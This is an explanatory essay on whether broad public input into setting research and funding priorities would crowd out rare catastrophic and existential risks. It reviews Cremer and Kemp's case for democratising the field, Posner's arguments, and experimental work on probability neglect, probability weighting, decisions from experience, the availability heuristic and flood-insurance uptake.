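# Whether Broad Public Input Would Crowd Out Low-Probability Catastrophic Risks

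## What is the worry about public input and rare catastrophes?

A tail risk is a very harmful outcome that is unlikely in any given year, such as a large asteroid impact or the release of an engineered virus that kills much of humanity. The worst tail risks are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A chance that is small each year can be large over a century. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to the UK Parliament that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is very roughly one in six, or a little under 0.2% a year if the chance is the same every year.

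Researchers, officials and donors now make most decisions about which catastrophic risks to study and pay to prevent. This is called agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems receive attention, research and money, as distinct from how to solve them. Some critics want the public to take part in it. A common objection is that the public would choose harms it can see, and that rare catastrophes would be crowded out, losing attention or money because those harms gained it.

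### The case for a public say

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued for a public role. Both worked in the field at the time, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argue that one school of thought, the "techno-utopian approach", has shaped most of the influential writing on existential risk. It combines three positions. Transhumanism holds that there is value in people becoming something beyond human. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do today. Cremer and Kemp consider each position uncommon and the combination rare, and they cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the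 wider family to which utilitarianism belongs.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the field of existential risk undemocratic partly because of who works in it and who funds it. In the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*, they use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite: a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most of the field is based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires supply a disproportionate share of its money. By late 2021, one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Cremer and Kemp reject the possible defence that scholars only explore ideas and decide nothing, because the same scholars advise governments and existential risk already appears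 in a report by the UN Secretary-General.

The rest of the charge concerns values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential catastrophe so that humanity suffers one if it never reaches technological maturity. This puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Someone who cares more about equality than about technology would list different dangers, so the choice of definition partly determines which dangers count. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that most people would want to avoid extinction itself.

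They want the public involved because the future of the species concerns everyone, and because they think varied groups reason better than uniform ones. They also expect ordinary citizens to veto extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people to improve the odds of a vast future civilisation by a tiny amount. Their proposals include using citizens' assemblies and surveys to learn which futures people prefer, and involving researchers from more varied backgrounds. Deliberative assemblies would consider policy recommendations, which would also need approval from a wider pool of citizens.

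Cremer (2021) went further on funding in the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. Cremer asked effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose donors support much of this research, to break up its big funding bodies, make funding decisions transparent and allow bottom-up control over who receives grants. These proposals would expose tail risks to public preference more than the earlier ones, because people who distribute the money decide which dangers are studied at all, whereas citizens who only approve or reject recommendations leave researchers free to study what they like.

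### The objection and where it comes from

Written out as premises, the crowding-out objection runs like this:

1. People favour action against vivid, near-term harms over action against rare ones.
2. Public input passes that preference on to the agenda.
3. Attention and money are scarce, so a gain for one problem is a loss for another.
4. Tail risks therefore lose attention and money when the public gains a say.

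The conclusion also assumes that the experts and donors who set the agenda now are less prone than the public to neglect rare catastrophes, though its proponents often leave this unstated.

Much of the reasoning goes back to *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book by the US appeals judge Richard Posner. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, summarises his view that catastrophic risks receive less attention than their severity warrants, partly because psychological, cultural and social factors make it hard to think clearly about them. In The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* (2006), Posner said that people everywhere tend to dismiss low probabilities, which weakens support for paying for precautions. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, he wrote in a blog post, excerpted in The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011), that preparation would have meant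 higher taxes or less money for services that voters enjoy now. He thought politicians would take a long view if their constituents did, but he doubted that constituents' concern for their children and grandchildren was strong enough.

But Posner was explaining why ordinary representative governments neglect such risks, and some of his explanations have nothing to do with how voters judge risk. Politicians serve short terms, officials have so much to attend to that they ignore risks below some threshold, and small countries wait for large ones to pay. These explanations don't show whether a citizens' assembly would do worse than a legislature. Parson also corrects the psychology by pointing out that people tend to ignore very small risks unless the risks are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, in which case they tend to overestimate them. Many of the catastrophes in dispute are all three.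 The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "probability neglect", in which people focus on how bad an outcome is and think little about how likely it is, would also make them worry too much.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a longer list of reasons to expect people to neglect catastrophic risks. He suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it, an idea that the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has developed into a general account of rare disasters. Yudkowsky also describes scope neglect, the tendency to value a benefit with little regard to its size. In one study, three groups were willing to pay on average $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. He adds that people may prefer charitable causes with a better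 chance of success, even when the stakes are much lower. These points concern what people prefer, and Yudkowsky makes no argument about democracy. He applies his findings to experts as well, and warns readers against accusing an opponent of bias before finding an error of fact.

Readers replying to Cremer and Kemp online turned these ideas into a prediction about public control of funds. One thought it highly likely that money for AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would fall dramatically if a citizens' assembly allocated everything that donors now give for the sake of the long-term future. Another replied that this was intuition without evidence, and that it assumed the present allocation was correct, which Cremer and Kemp had questioned. A third, who had defended the paper on other points, thought that democratic funders would rule out bets with long odds and large payoffs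 and would be unable to find neglected causes. That argument does not depend on bias, because a cause that needs majority approval has to be popular before it receives money, even if every citizen judges probabilities perfectly.

Cremer and Kemp anticipated the charge of public bias and reject it. They cite surveys that find little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. They also cite the frequent complaint that citizens are too cautious about genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. They argue that voters are unlikely to tolerate catastrophic risks "if they know they themselves could be affected". This argument depends largely on voters knowing about the risks, and some tail risks are much more obscure than nuclear war or climate change.

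Their claim that diverse groups judge better also has a weak point. As one of the online critics noted, the results behind it assume that voters do not err systematically. Pooling people's judgments cancels many of their errors when those errors point in different directions, but it does not remove an error that nearly everyone shares, however many people take part. So if people in general underrate rare events, a larger electorate will too, and if they overrate frightening ones, wider participation could move money towards tail risks.

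### An example with invented numbers

Suppose harm A kills 10,000 people every year, while harm B has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected loss from B, which is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, is 0.001 × 100,000,000, or 100,000 deaths a year. This is ten times the loss from A.

The chance that B does not happen in fifty years is 0.999^50, or about 95%. Over that time, voters would see 500,000 deaths from A and most likely none from B, and they might well decide that the money spent on B was wasted. A politician has a 99.6% chance of finishing a four-year term before B happens.

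A voter can reasonably put A first. The expected losses are equal when B's yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, so anyone who thinks the true chance is lower than that should favour A. Expected loss also doesn't determine how much to spend. Parson observes that if no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the best amount to spend on avoiding it is zero. Cremer and Kemp object more generally to expected-loss calculations because the probabilities of most existential risks are highly uncertain, and multiplying them by the losses can make a personal judgment look objective.

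Real estimates are often closer together than the invented ones. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, considers a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. He argues that warning systems and public education would cost less than the losses they prevent. For asteroids, Parson gives an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. Judged by expected deaths, a public that ranked a harm like A above asteroids would not be making a mistake, unless it also counted the future generations that an extinction would prevent. Some disasters are also more likely than they feel. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the yearly chance of the New Orleans flood at 0.33%, which adds up to almost 10% over thirty years.

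### Ignorance, low priority and political failure

"The public neglects rare catastrophes" can mean that people do not know of a risk, that they know of it but rank it low, or that they rank it high but the political process drops it. Posner has suggested all three. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports a talk in which he said that the public has a limited grasp of how techniques such as gene splicing could help a terrorist. Information might cure that ignorance, but information alone might change little if, as he has also said, people write off low probabilities, because that is a matter of priority. He attributes this tendency to limited mental capacity rather than stupidity. In a passage of *Catastrophe* quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate*, he says this limit forces people to be selective about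 what they attend to.

There is some direct testimony of political failure. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people concerned with the governance of AI or biotechnology, including officials from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies find it very hard to win steady funding from year to year. Another interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no room to think beyond the next thing. Nathan and Hyams conclude that policymakers may neglect small, long-term risks of very bad outcomes because these seldom appear to be immediate issues. The sample was small and recruited largely through contacts, so it can't show how common this is, but the interviewees describe governments neglecting risks that voters had not rejected.

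In the same interviews, however, one interviewee described helping a congressional staffer change a small piece of language in a directive, and a significant sum went to ethics research relevant to catastrophic risk. By this account, the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. Obscurity can therefore help efforts to reduce tail risks as well as hurt them, and wider public scrutiny might block changes like this one.

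The objection that public input would crowd out rare catastrophes holds only if the public doesn't know about them or gives them low priority. If people already rank a catastrophe high and officials drop it, more public input would help keep it on the agenda.

### Polls, elections, rankings and assemblies

The premise that public input puts people's preferences on the agenda is more plausible for some kinds of input than for others. Answering a poll takes little effort, and the result depends on the wording. A prompted question names the issue ("How worried are you about an engineered pandemic?"), while an open-ended one asks people to name the problems that matter to them. Only the open-ended question measures salience, which is how readily people name an issue, or act on it, without being prompted. When prompted, a large majority may say they worry about a danger that hardly anyone would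 have brought up.

In an election, voters choose between candidates who each hold positions on dozens of issues. The risk of a rare catastrophe affects the result only if the candidates differ on it and enough voters care about the difference, so even a widely shared concern can have no effect. Ranking exercises, in which people order a list of dangers or divide a fixed budget among them, come closest to the choice the objection describes, because giving one danger more priority means giving another less. Their results depend on who wrote the list and what participants learn about the odds.

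In a citizens' assembly, members drawn by lot hear from experts and discuss the question before they decide. Ignorance is much less of an obstacle there than in a poll, because the experts can explain the risk first. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has devised four tests that such an assembly could realistically use to judge whether a precaution is proportionate: permissibility in principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency. He tries them out on border and school closures in the COVID-19 pandemic and then considers the risk of future pandemics.

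Cremer and Kemp's definition of democracy requires both deliberation and a way of adding up preferences, such as a majority vote, among people with equal power. A bad result in an opinion poll is therefore weak evidence against their proposal. They also report that concern and readiness to act often rise when citizens deliberate, and they cite climate assemblies that recommended sweeping policy changes. But the organisers had already chosen climate change as the subject, so the results do not show whether citizens free to choose among problems would pick a rare catastrophe.

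## Do people ignore small probabilities or exaggerate them?

The crowding-out objection assumes that people favour action against vivid, near-term harms over action against rare ones. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people respond to it almost as strongly when it is unlikely as when it is likely, so they overreact to unlikely horrors. He uses the term for people's neglect of how likely an outcome is, though it can be misread as neglect of unlikely outcomes. On its own, probability neglect predicts that the public would give too much attention to a vivid but unlikely catastrophe.

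Sunstein distinguishes probability neglect from the availability heuristic, which distorts people's estimates of the odds because they judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who neglect probability may estimate the odds accurately but give them little weight, as when they stop flying after a crash while admitting that the risk is exceedingly small.

### Paying to avoid shocks and cancer

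Sunstein considers an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) the clearest confirmation. Some participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined some chance of a $20 penalty. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10.

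If payments rose in proportion to probability, people who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock would pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance. The median answer was about $7. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) gives a median of $19.86 for avoiding a certain shock, almost double the figure for a 99% chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that emotional outcomes make people more sensitive to departures from impossibility and certainty, and less sensitive to changes in between. If they are right, concern about a frightening disaster jumps most when people first accept that it could happen.

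Sunstein then asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, an issue the US Environmental Protection Agency was considering at the time. He randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and two a risk of 1 in 100,000. One group at each risk level also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the experiment with 67 Harvard law students in 2008. The table gives the mean payment in each group, with the median in brackets.

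| Group | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain description | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) |
| Chicago, gruesome description | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, plain description | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, gruesome description | $212 ($200) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence of an effect of emotion. The Harvard results are stronger evidence. Students there paid about four times as much to remove the larger risk as the smaller one when the description was plain, but only 18% more when it was gruesome, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gruesome wording more than tripled the mean payment to remove the smaller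 risk and had little effect on the payment for the larger one.

Some of this insensitivity may come from the answer sheet, which offered $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 and "$800 or more". A student who would pay $100 to remove the larger risk might reasonably have paid $10 to remove the smaller one, but the sheet had nothing between $0 and $25. The sheet can't explain the contrast between the plain and gruesome groups, since both used it. The question also asked about eliminating the risk. People pay extra to bring a risk down to zero, but few measures against a tail risk could be guaranteed to do that.

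Students risk nothing when they name a hypothetical payment, so Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked the Harvard students how much they would demand to accept a real shock. The experimenters set a secret price, and any student who demanded less was to face the shock and be paid the secret price. Among students facing a shock that day, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. The groups were small, 12 and 23 students, and a few very large demands pulled the means far above the medians.

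Emotion may not be the whole cause. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that people can easily combine an amount of money with a probability to get at least a rough expected value. This is harder with an electric shock, which isn't a number. People may therefore respond weakly to the odds of any non-monetary outcome, whether or not it frightens them.

In a tighter comparison, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014, *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*) asked forty students at the University of Basel to put a price on avoiding each of twelve drug side effects, such as insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with stated chances of side effects, and between matching pairs of lotteries in which their own prices replaced the side effects. On average, their choices differed between the two versions 46% of the time. They picked the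 option with the better expected value in 61% of the money problems and 49% of the drug problems. In a further study, Pachur and colleagues tracked which information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were emotional.

The emotional outcomes in this research were also the non-monetary ones, so it doesn't settle whether emotion or the absence of money makes people less sensitive to probability. The answer hardly matters for a disaster that already terrifies people. It matters more for an obscure one, because if McGraw, Shafir and Todorov are right, people will respond weakly to its probability even if it doesn't frighten them.

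### How much extra weight small probabilities get

Even without strong emotion, people tend to choose as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured this by having 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 about as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is only $4. From such choices Tversky and Kahneman fitted a weighting function:

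w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, and w(p) is the weight it appears to carry in the person's choices. The number g controls how far the two differ. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At these values, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The weight describes choices rather than beliefs, so someone can know that a chance is 1% and still choose as if it were higher.

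For a 0.1% chance of a loss, p is 0.001. Raising it to the power 0.69 gives about 0.0085, and raising 0.999 to the same power gives about 0.9993. Their sum is 1.0078, which becomes about 1.011 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0085 by 1.011 gives a weight of about 0.0084, so people would choose as if a 0.1% chance were about 0.8%. The same calculation turns a 1% chance into about 4%, and a 99% chance into about 94.5%.

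These weights come close to predicting the payments for the $20 penalty in the shock experiment. They predict 80 cents (4% of $20) and $18.90 (94.5%), and the actual medians were $1 and $18. They do badly at predicting the payments for the shock itself, which were $7 and $10. To produce those with the same formula, g would have to fall below 0.1, which means almost ignoring probability.

In the previous section's invented example, the rare harm, B, has ten times the expected loss of the yearly harm, A. Probability weighting by itself would make people give B even more weight. If they weighted its probability as these students did for money, B would count 84 times as much as A. Tversky and Kahneman also found that each additional dollar of loss mattered a little less than the one before. Including that effect lowers the ratio to about 28, still well above ten. These figures come from gambles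 of a few hundred dollars and may well not hold for millions of deaths, and the scope neglect that Yudkowsky described could shrink the ratio much further.

The formula is least reliable for the probabilities that matter here. Tversky and Kahneman report a reasonably good fit between 5% and 95%, so the weights for 0.1% and 1% are extrapolations. They also warn that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

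Other results suggest that people barely distinguish one tiny probability from another. Sunstein describes a study in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked people what they would pay to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. The mean amounts did not differ. The weighting function would predict roughly a 24-fold difference in weight for a hundredfold difference in probability. Each participant saw only one of the risks, and a number like 1 in 1,000,000 is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. But comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. In another study Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

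### Rare events that people learn about from experience

Participants in all these experiments were told the odds. Outside a laboratory, people often have to learn from experience how common something is. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed that this can lead people to give rare events too little weight instead of too much.

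Researchers gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of options. Half the students read each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press either as often as they liked to see sample outcomes. They then chose one button for a single draw that counted towards their pay.

One problem resembled a decision about insurance. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. Of those who read a description of the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons. In another problem, students chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3. The rarer prize attracted 64% of those who read the description and 12% of those who learned from experience. In all six problems, the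 two groups differed in the direction they would if people who learn from experience underweight rare events, though one of the differences was not statistically significant.

Much of the explanation is that people sample too little. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. A student who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time (0.9^7 = 0.48). Across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the others.

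Psychologists disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn the odds from experience. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people choose differently from experience than from a description because of sampling error. On this view, people choose sensibly given what they have seen, but they have seen too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. Accurate figures, which a citizens' assembly could supply, should correct much of the error if Fox and Hadar are right. But if Barron and Ursino are right, experience may continue to push people towards complacency even after they know the odds.

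Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability of 20% or less as rare, so their events were far more common than most catastrophes. A lower probability makes the sampling problem worse. Fifty years would most likely pass without harm B, so a voter who relied on experience alone would have no reason to worry about it.

Experience can also make a specialist calmer than the public. Hertwig and colleagues use the example of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. A parent may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it, while a doctor may have vaccinated many children and never seen one. Even if both know the statistic, they can disagree about the vaccine because of the doctor's experience.

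### Paying nothing or paying far too much

When people make opposite errors, an average can hide them. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey studied what people would pay to insure against unlikely losses. The bids were bimodal, with some people bidding zero or close to it and others bidding far more than the expected loss.

Sunstein interprets this as a threshold. People treat a risk as zero below some level of probability, but once it comes "on-screen", they pay a large amount for protection. He cites another study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That is sensible for one trip, but over 40,000 trips, about two a day for 55 years, the risk adds up to a 1% chance of death.

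Because people fall into these two clusters, the outcome of public input could depend on how organisers combine opinions. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens would spend nothing on a tail risk, and the other 40 would spend five times its expected loss. Averaging their preferred budgets would give the risk twice its expected loss, while a vote on whether to spend anything would give it nothing. The preferences are the same in both cases, so a claim that "the public" would neglect a risk is incomplete without an account of how the public would decide.

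### Dividing money among extinction risks

Electric shocks and gambles over a few dollars involve far lower stakes than extinction. Two recent studies come somewhat closer by making survival depend on how participants divide money.

The preprint *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game of 100 rounds. Each round carries a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction", which wipes out the player's accumulated bonus and ends any further earnings. Players can spend some of their earnings on safety, and every £0.02 halves the risk in that round. A player who faced the lowest risk in every round and never spent anything on safety would have only about an 8% chance of reaching the end.

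The same £0.02 reduces a 10% risk by five percentage points but a 2.5% risk by only one and a quarter, so it is worth spending more in the more dangerous rounds. Players adjusted too little, overspending on the small risks and underspending on the larger ones. They also failed to change their spending properly as the game went on. As a result, they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. This seems closer to the flat response to probability in the shock and insurance studies, where people give too much weight to the unlikely outcome and too little to the likelier one, than to a general neglect of catastrophe or a general panic about it. However, the smallest risk in the game was still 2.5% per round, and the repeated rounds reminded players of it. People get no such reminder of a danger they have put out of mind for decades.

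Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied something like a public budget rather than private earnings. Participants played the director of an organisation and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three existential risks, aiming to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters happened. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. The experiments had 2,072 participants in total.

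The best allocation is not obvious, because humanity has to survive every risk, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. If the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and of surviving another is 40%, humanity has a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 40% to 80% doubles that to 3.2%, but raising the 4% to only 9% gives 3.6%. A small improvement against the more likely disaster can therefore help more than a large one against the less likely disaster.

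In the first experiment, 783 American participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They responded fairly well to how much good the money would do, but much less to how likely each disaster was. Elga and colleagues described the choices with a simple rule that weights the two factors separately. Participants' weight on the effect of the money was about four-fifths of the best value, but their weight on the chance of surviving the disaster was only about a quarter of it.

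People who divide a budget too evenly give something to every item on the list, so this error would protect funding for rare catastrophic risks. But all three items were existential risks that the experimenters had chosen, and many of the probabilities were far too high for tail risks. The result doesn't show how people would divide money between an extinction risk and hospitals.

### Which error is likely for which risk

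These studies suggest that rarity alone does not make people disregard a danger. People are likely to exaggerate a small probability when someone describes the danger to them, when the outcome frightens or angers them, and when the probability is above their threshold of concern. They are likely to ignore it when they judge from experience and haven't encountered the danger, when the outcome stirs little emotion, or when the probability seems too small to matter. So the objection's first premise is plausible for some tail risks and probably wrong for others.

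These conditions often have opposing effects. Zeckhauser and Sunstein discuss a study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998) that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a gas that can collect in basements. Nuclear waste provokes outrage because someone else imposes the risk, and people reacted no more strongly to it when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 1,000,000. With radon, the difference in probability mattered. Even when the two risks were identical, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. The outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. An engineered virus is more like nuclear waste, since someone would be to blame, and a supervolcano is more like radon. On this evidence, the virus should attract much more public concern, even at the same odds.

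A public process can also take people from ignoring a risk to exaggerating it. Members of a citizens' assembly who have never thought about a catastrophe will hear it described, which could lift it over their threshold for concern. Sunstein cites research in which discussing a low-probability risk made people more worried, even when the discussion consisted mostly of trustworthy assurances that harm was very unlikely. He also reports an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people who received conflicting accounts of a danger gave more weight to the alarming one, whether it came from industry or from government. An assembly that hears experts disagree about a tail risk might therefore end up more worried than the evidence justifies. Its members could also become more accurate, since comparisons with familiar risks reduce the effect of outrage. In the study of nuclear waste and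 radon, such comparisons cut that effect to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference in risk, which is still very large.

### From private choices to public priorities

Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that if people react unusually strongly to low-probability catastrophes, a democratic government will probably do the same, either because it responds to voters or because its officials share voters' habits. They also accept that people who neglect probability will respond too weakly to likely dangers. But most of their experimental evidence concerns what individuals would pay to protect themselves, and public decisions differ from that in several ways.

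People who buy insurance bear the full cost of overreacting to a risk, whereas people who demand government action often expect someone else to pay, so they can more easily demand too much. Sunstein argues that people think more about probability when they can plainly see what they would lose by ignoring it. He cites a study in which frequent travellers, who would spend the most time in airport queues, were less willing to accept delays and costs to reduce an already small risk of an air disaster. An opinion poll that asks whether the government should do more about a risk without mentioning cost therefore invites overreaction, whereas an exercise with a fixed budget shows participants the cost.

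People may also decide differently in a group than alone. There is little research on this for extinction risks. The planned study *Stage 1 Registered Report: Collective Decision-Making Under Extinction Risk* would compare decisions people make individually with decisions in which players share the costs and benefits of safety. When these are shared, a player who judges the probability correctly might still spend too little because they expect others to pay.

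Sunstein notes that a person can sensibly ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk, but that if 200 million people face it, a government should expect about 400 of them to suffer the harm. A tail risk threatens everyone at once. A 1-in-500,000 yearly chance of losing all 200 million people has the same expected loss, but in almost every year nobody dies. A citizen who ignores personal risks that small will probably dismiss this one too, and one who pictures the deaths may exaggerate it. The experiments can show that both reactions exist, but not how many voters would have each.

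## Do disasters without precedent escape public attention?

An engineered virus killing most of humanity has never happened, so nobody can learn from experience how often it would, and some writers conclude that the public will ignore such dangers. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh, who points out that no human has seen a disease threaten the existence of the species or an asteroid on course to hit the planet. He thinks people therefore treat these threats as unreal, regardless of the statistics. His reasoning relies on the availability heuristic, under which an event should seem impossible if people can recall no examples of it.

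### Judging frequency from memory

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appears twice as often in first place as in third. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, and people took that ease as a sign of frequency. Offering money for accurate answers made no difference. Judging frequency by ease of recall usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it misleads people when something other than frequency affects what they remember.

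In these experiments, anyone could check the right answer by counting, which is impossible for a unique event. For such events, Tversky and Kahneman suggested, without testing it, that people make up stories leading from the present to the event and judge its likelihood by how easily a plausible story comes to mind. If none does, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, but a single compelling story can make it seem probable. They supposed that many readers had felt an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about one. So the paper that introduced the heuristic gives no reason to think that people must ignore an unprecedented event if they can picture it.

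In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) applied the idea to causes of death. They told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The table compares some of the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few huge answers) with the true figures and with the number of deaths that a local Oregon newspaper reported over 184 days in 1975.

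| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimated deaths a year | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The size of these errors depended partly on the starting figure. A second group, told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, including 88 for botulism. But both groups thought tornadoes killed at least five times as many people as lightning, when lightning killed slightly more, and both wrongly ranked homicide above suicide. These mistakes match the newspaper coverage. Across the whole list, people tended to give higher estimates for causes that received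 more coverage, and for causes that kill several people at once, than for others of similar frequency. This correlation doesn't show that coverage caused the errors, because editors may choose stories that readers already find memorable.

Smallpox killed nobody in the United States at the time, yet the average estimates were 88 deaths a year in one group and 37 in the other. The lack of recent cases evidently did not reduce people's estimates to zero. However, participants would have known of smallpox from history, and asking people for a number encourages them to give one above zero.

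Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by telling 30 students that memory, imagination and publicity distort such estimates, and urging them to resist these influences. Their estimates were no more accurate than those of students who received no warning. A citizens' assembly would probably gain little from a lecture on the availability heuristic. Giving members the true figures could correct their errors about tornadoes, but for an unprecedented catastrophe the assembly could offer them only experts' estimates.

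### Flood and earthquake insurance

The availability heuristic also predicts that concern will rise after a disaster and fade as people forget it. Flood insurance in the United States is a good test, because the federal government sets the price nationally and a local flood does not raise it. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) studied 643 large floods over 18 years. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with flood insurance rose by up to 9% and then steadily declined, with no detectable effect after nine years. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) also found a temporary increase, with a 7% rise in the year after a flood disaster declaration and no effect after five years.

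Most of these communities had decades of flood records and detailed public maps, so one more flood added little information about the odds. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used fifty years of records to update their beliefs, and their behaviour did not match the insurance data. Homeowners who forgot old floods, or gave them less weight, would fit the data better. Even if no one forgets, insurance will decline as people move in and out, provided newcomers count only the floods since they arrived. Gallagher found that it declined faster in growing communities.

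Homeowners also reacted to floods they had only heard about. In places that did not flood but shared a local television market with a flooded community, insurance rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community, and the effect lasted six years. The effect was the same size whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, so residents were probably responding more to the news reports than to what the flood implied about their own risk. Rickard, who used data on Facebook friendships, found that households bought more insurance after friends elsewhere suffered floods, and that the increase persisted. Second-hand examples can therefore change behaviour, sometimes for years, which matters for dangers that nobody has experienced directly.

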